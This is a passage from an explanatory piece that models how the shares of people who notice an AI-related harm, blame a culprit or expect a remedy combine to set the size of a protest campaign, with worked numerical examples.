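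Because the shares multiply, naming a culprit triples the campaign whatever the other shares are, which adds more people to a large campaign than to a small one. The share of people who notice the harm matters in the same way. If only 20 percent noticed and the opponent were as visible as in the first row, 6,000 people would take part, fewer than if most people noticed and the opponent were missing. Nobody has measured these shares for AI, so the example can't show which obstacle is largest.

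The calculation also leaves out people who notice the harm but blame nobody in particular. There are 640,000 of them in the case where only blame falls. If a quarter of them thought the government could fix the problem, and 5 percent of those took part, they would add 8,000 people and make up for half of the loss. If 10 percent thought so and 2 percent of those took part, they would add only 1,280. Demanding a remedy can partly replace blaming a culprit, but it is just as vulnerable to the belief that nobody can do anything.

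In practice, the shares also affect one another. Anger at a culprit may make people more willing to take part, so the lack of an opponent may account for part of the fall in participation. Confidence may also affect blame, as it seems to have done among the South Africans who recalled a successful protest. An early victory could therefore lead more of a campaign's supporters to believe in protest while leaving fewer able to say whom it is against.
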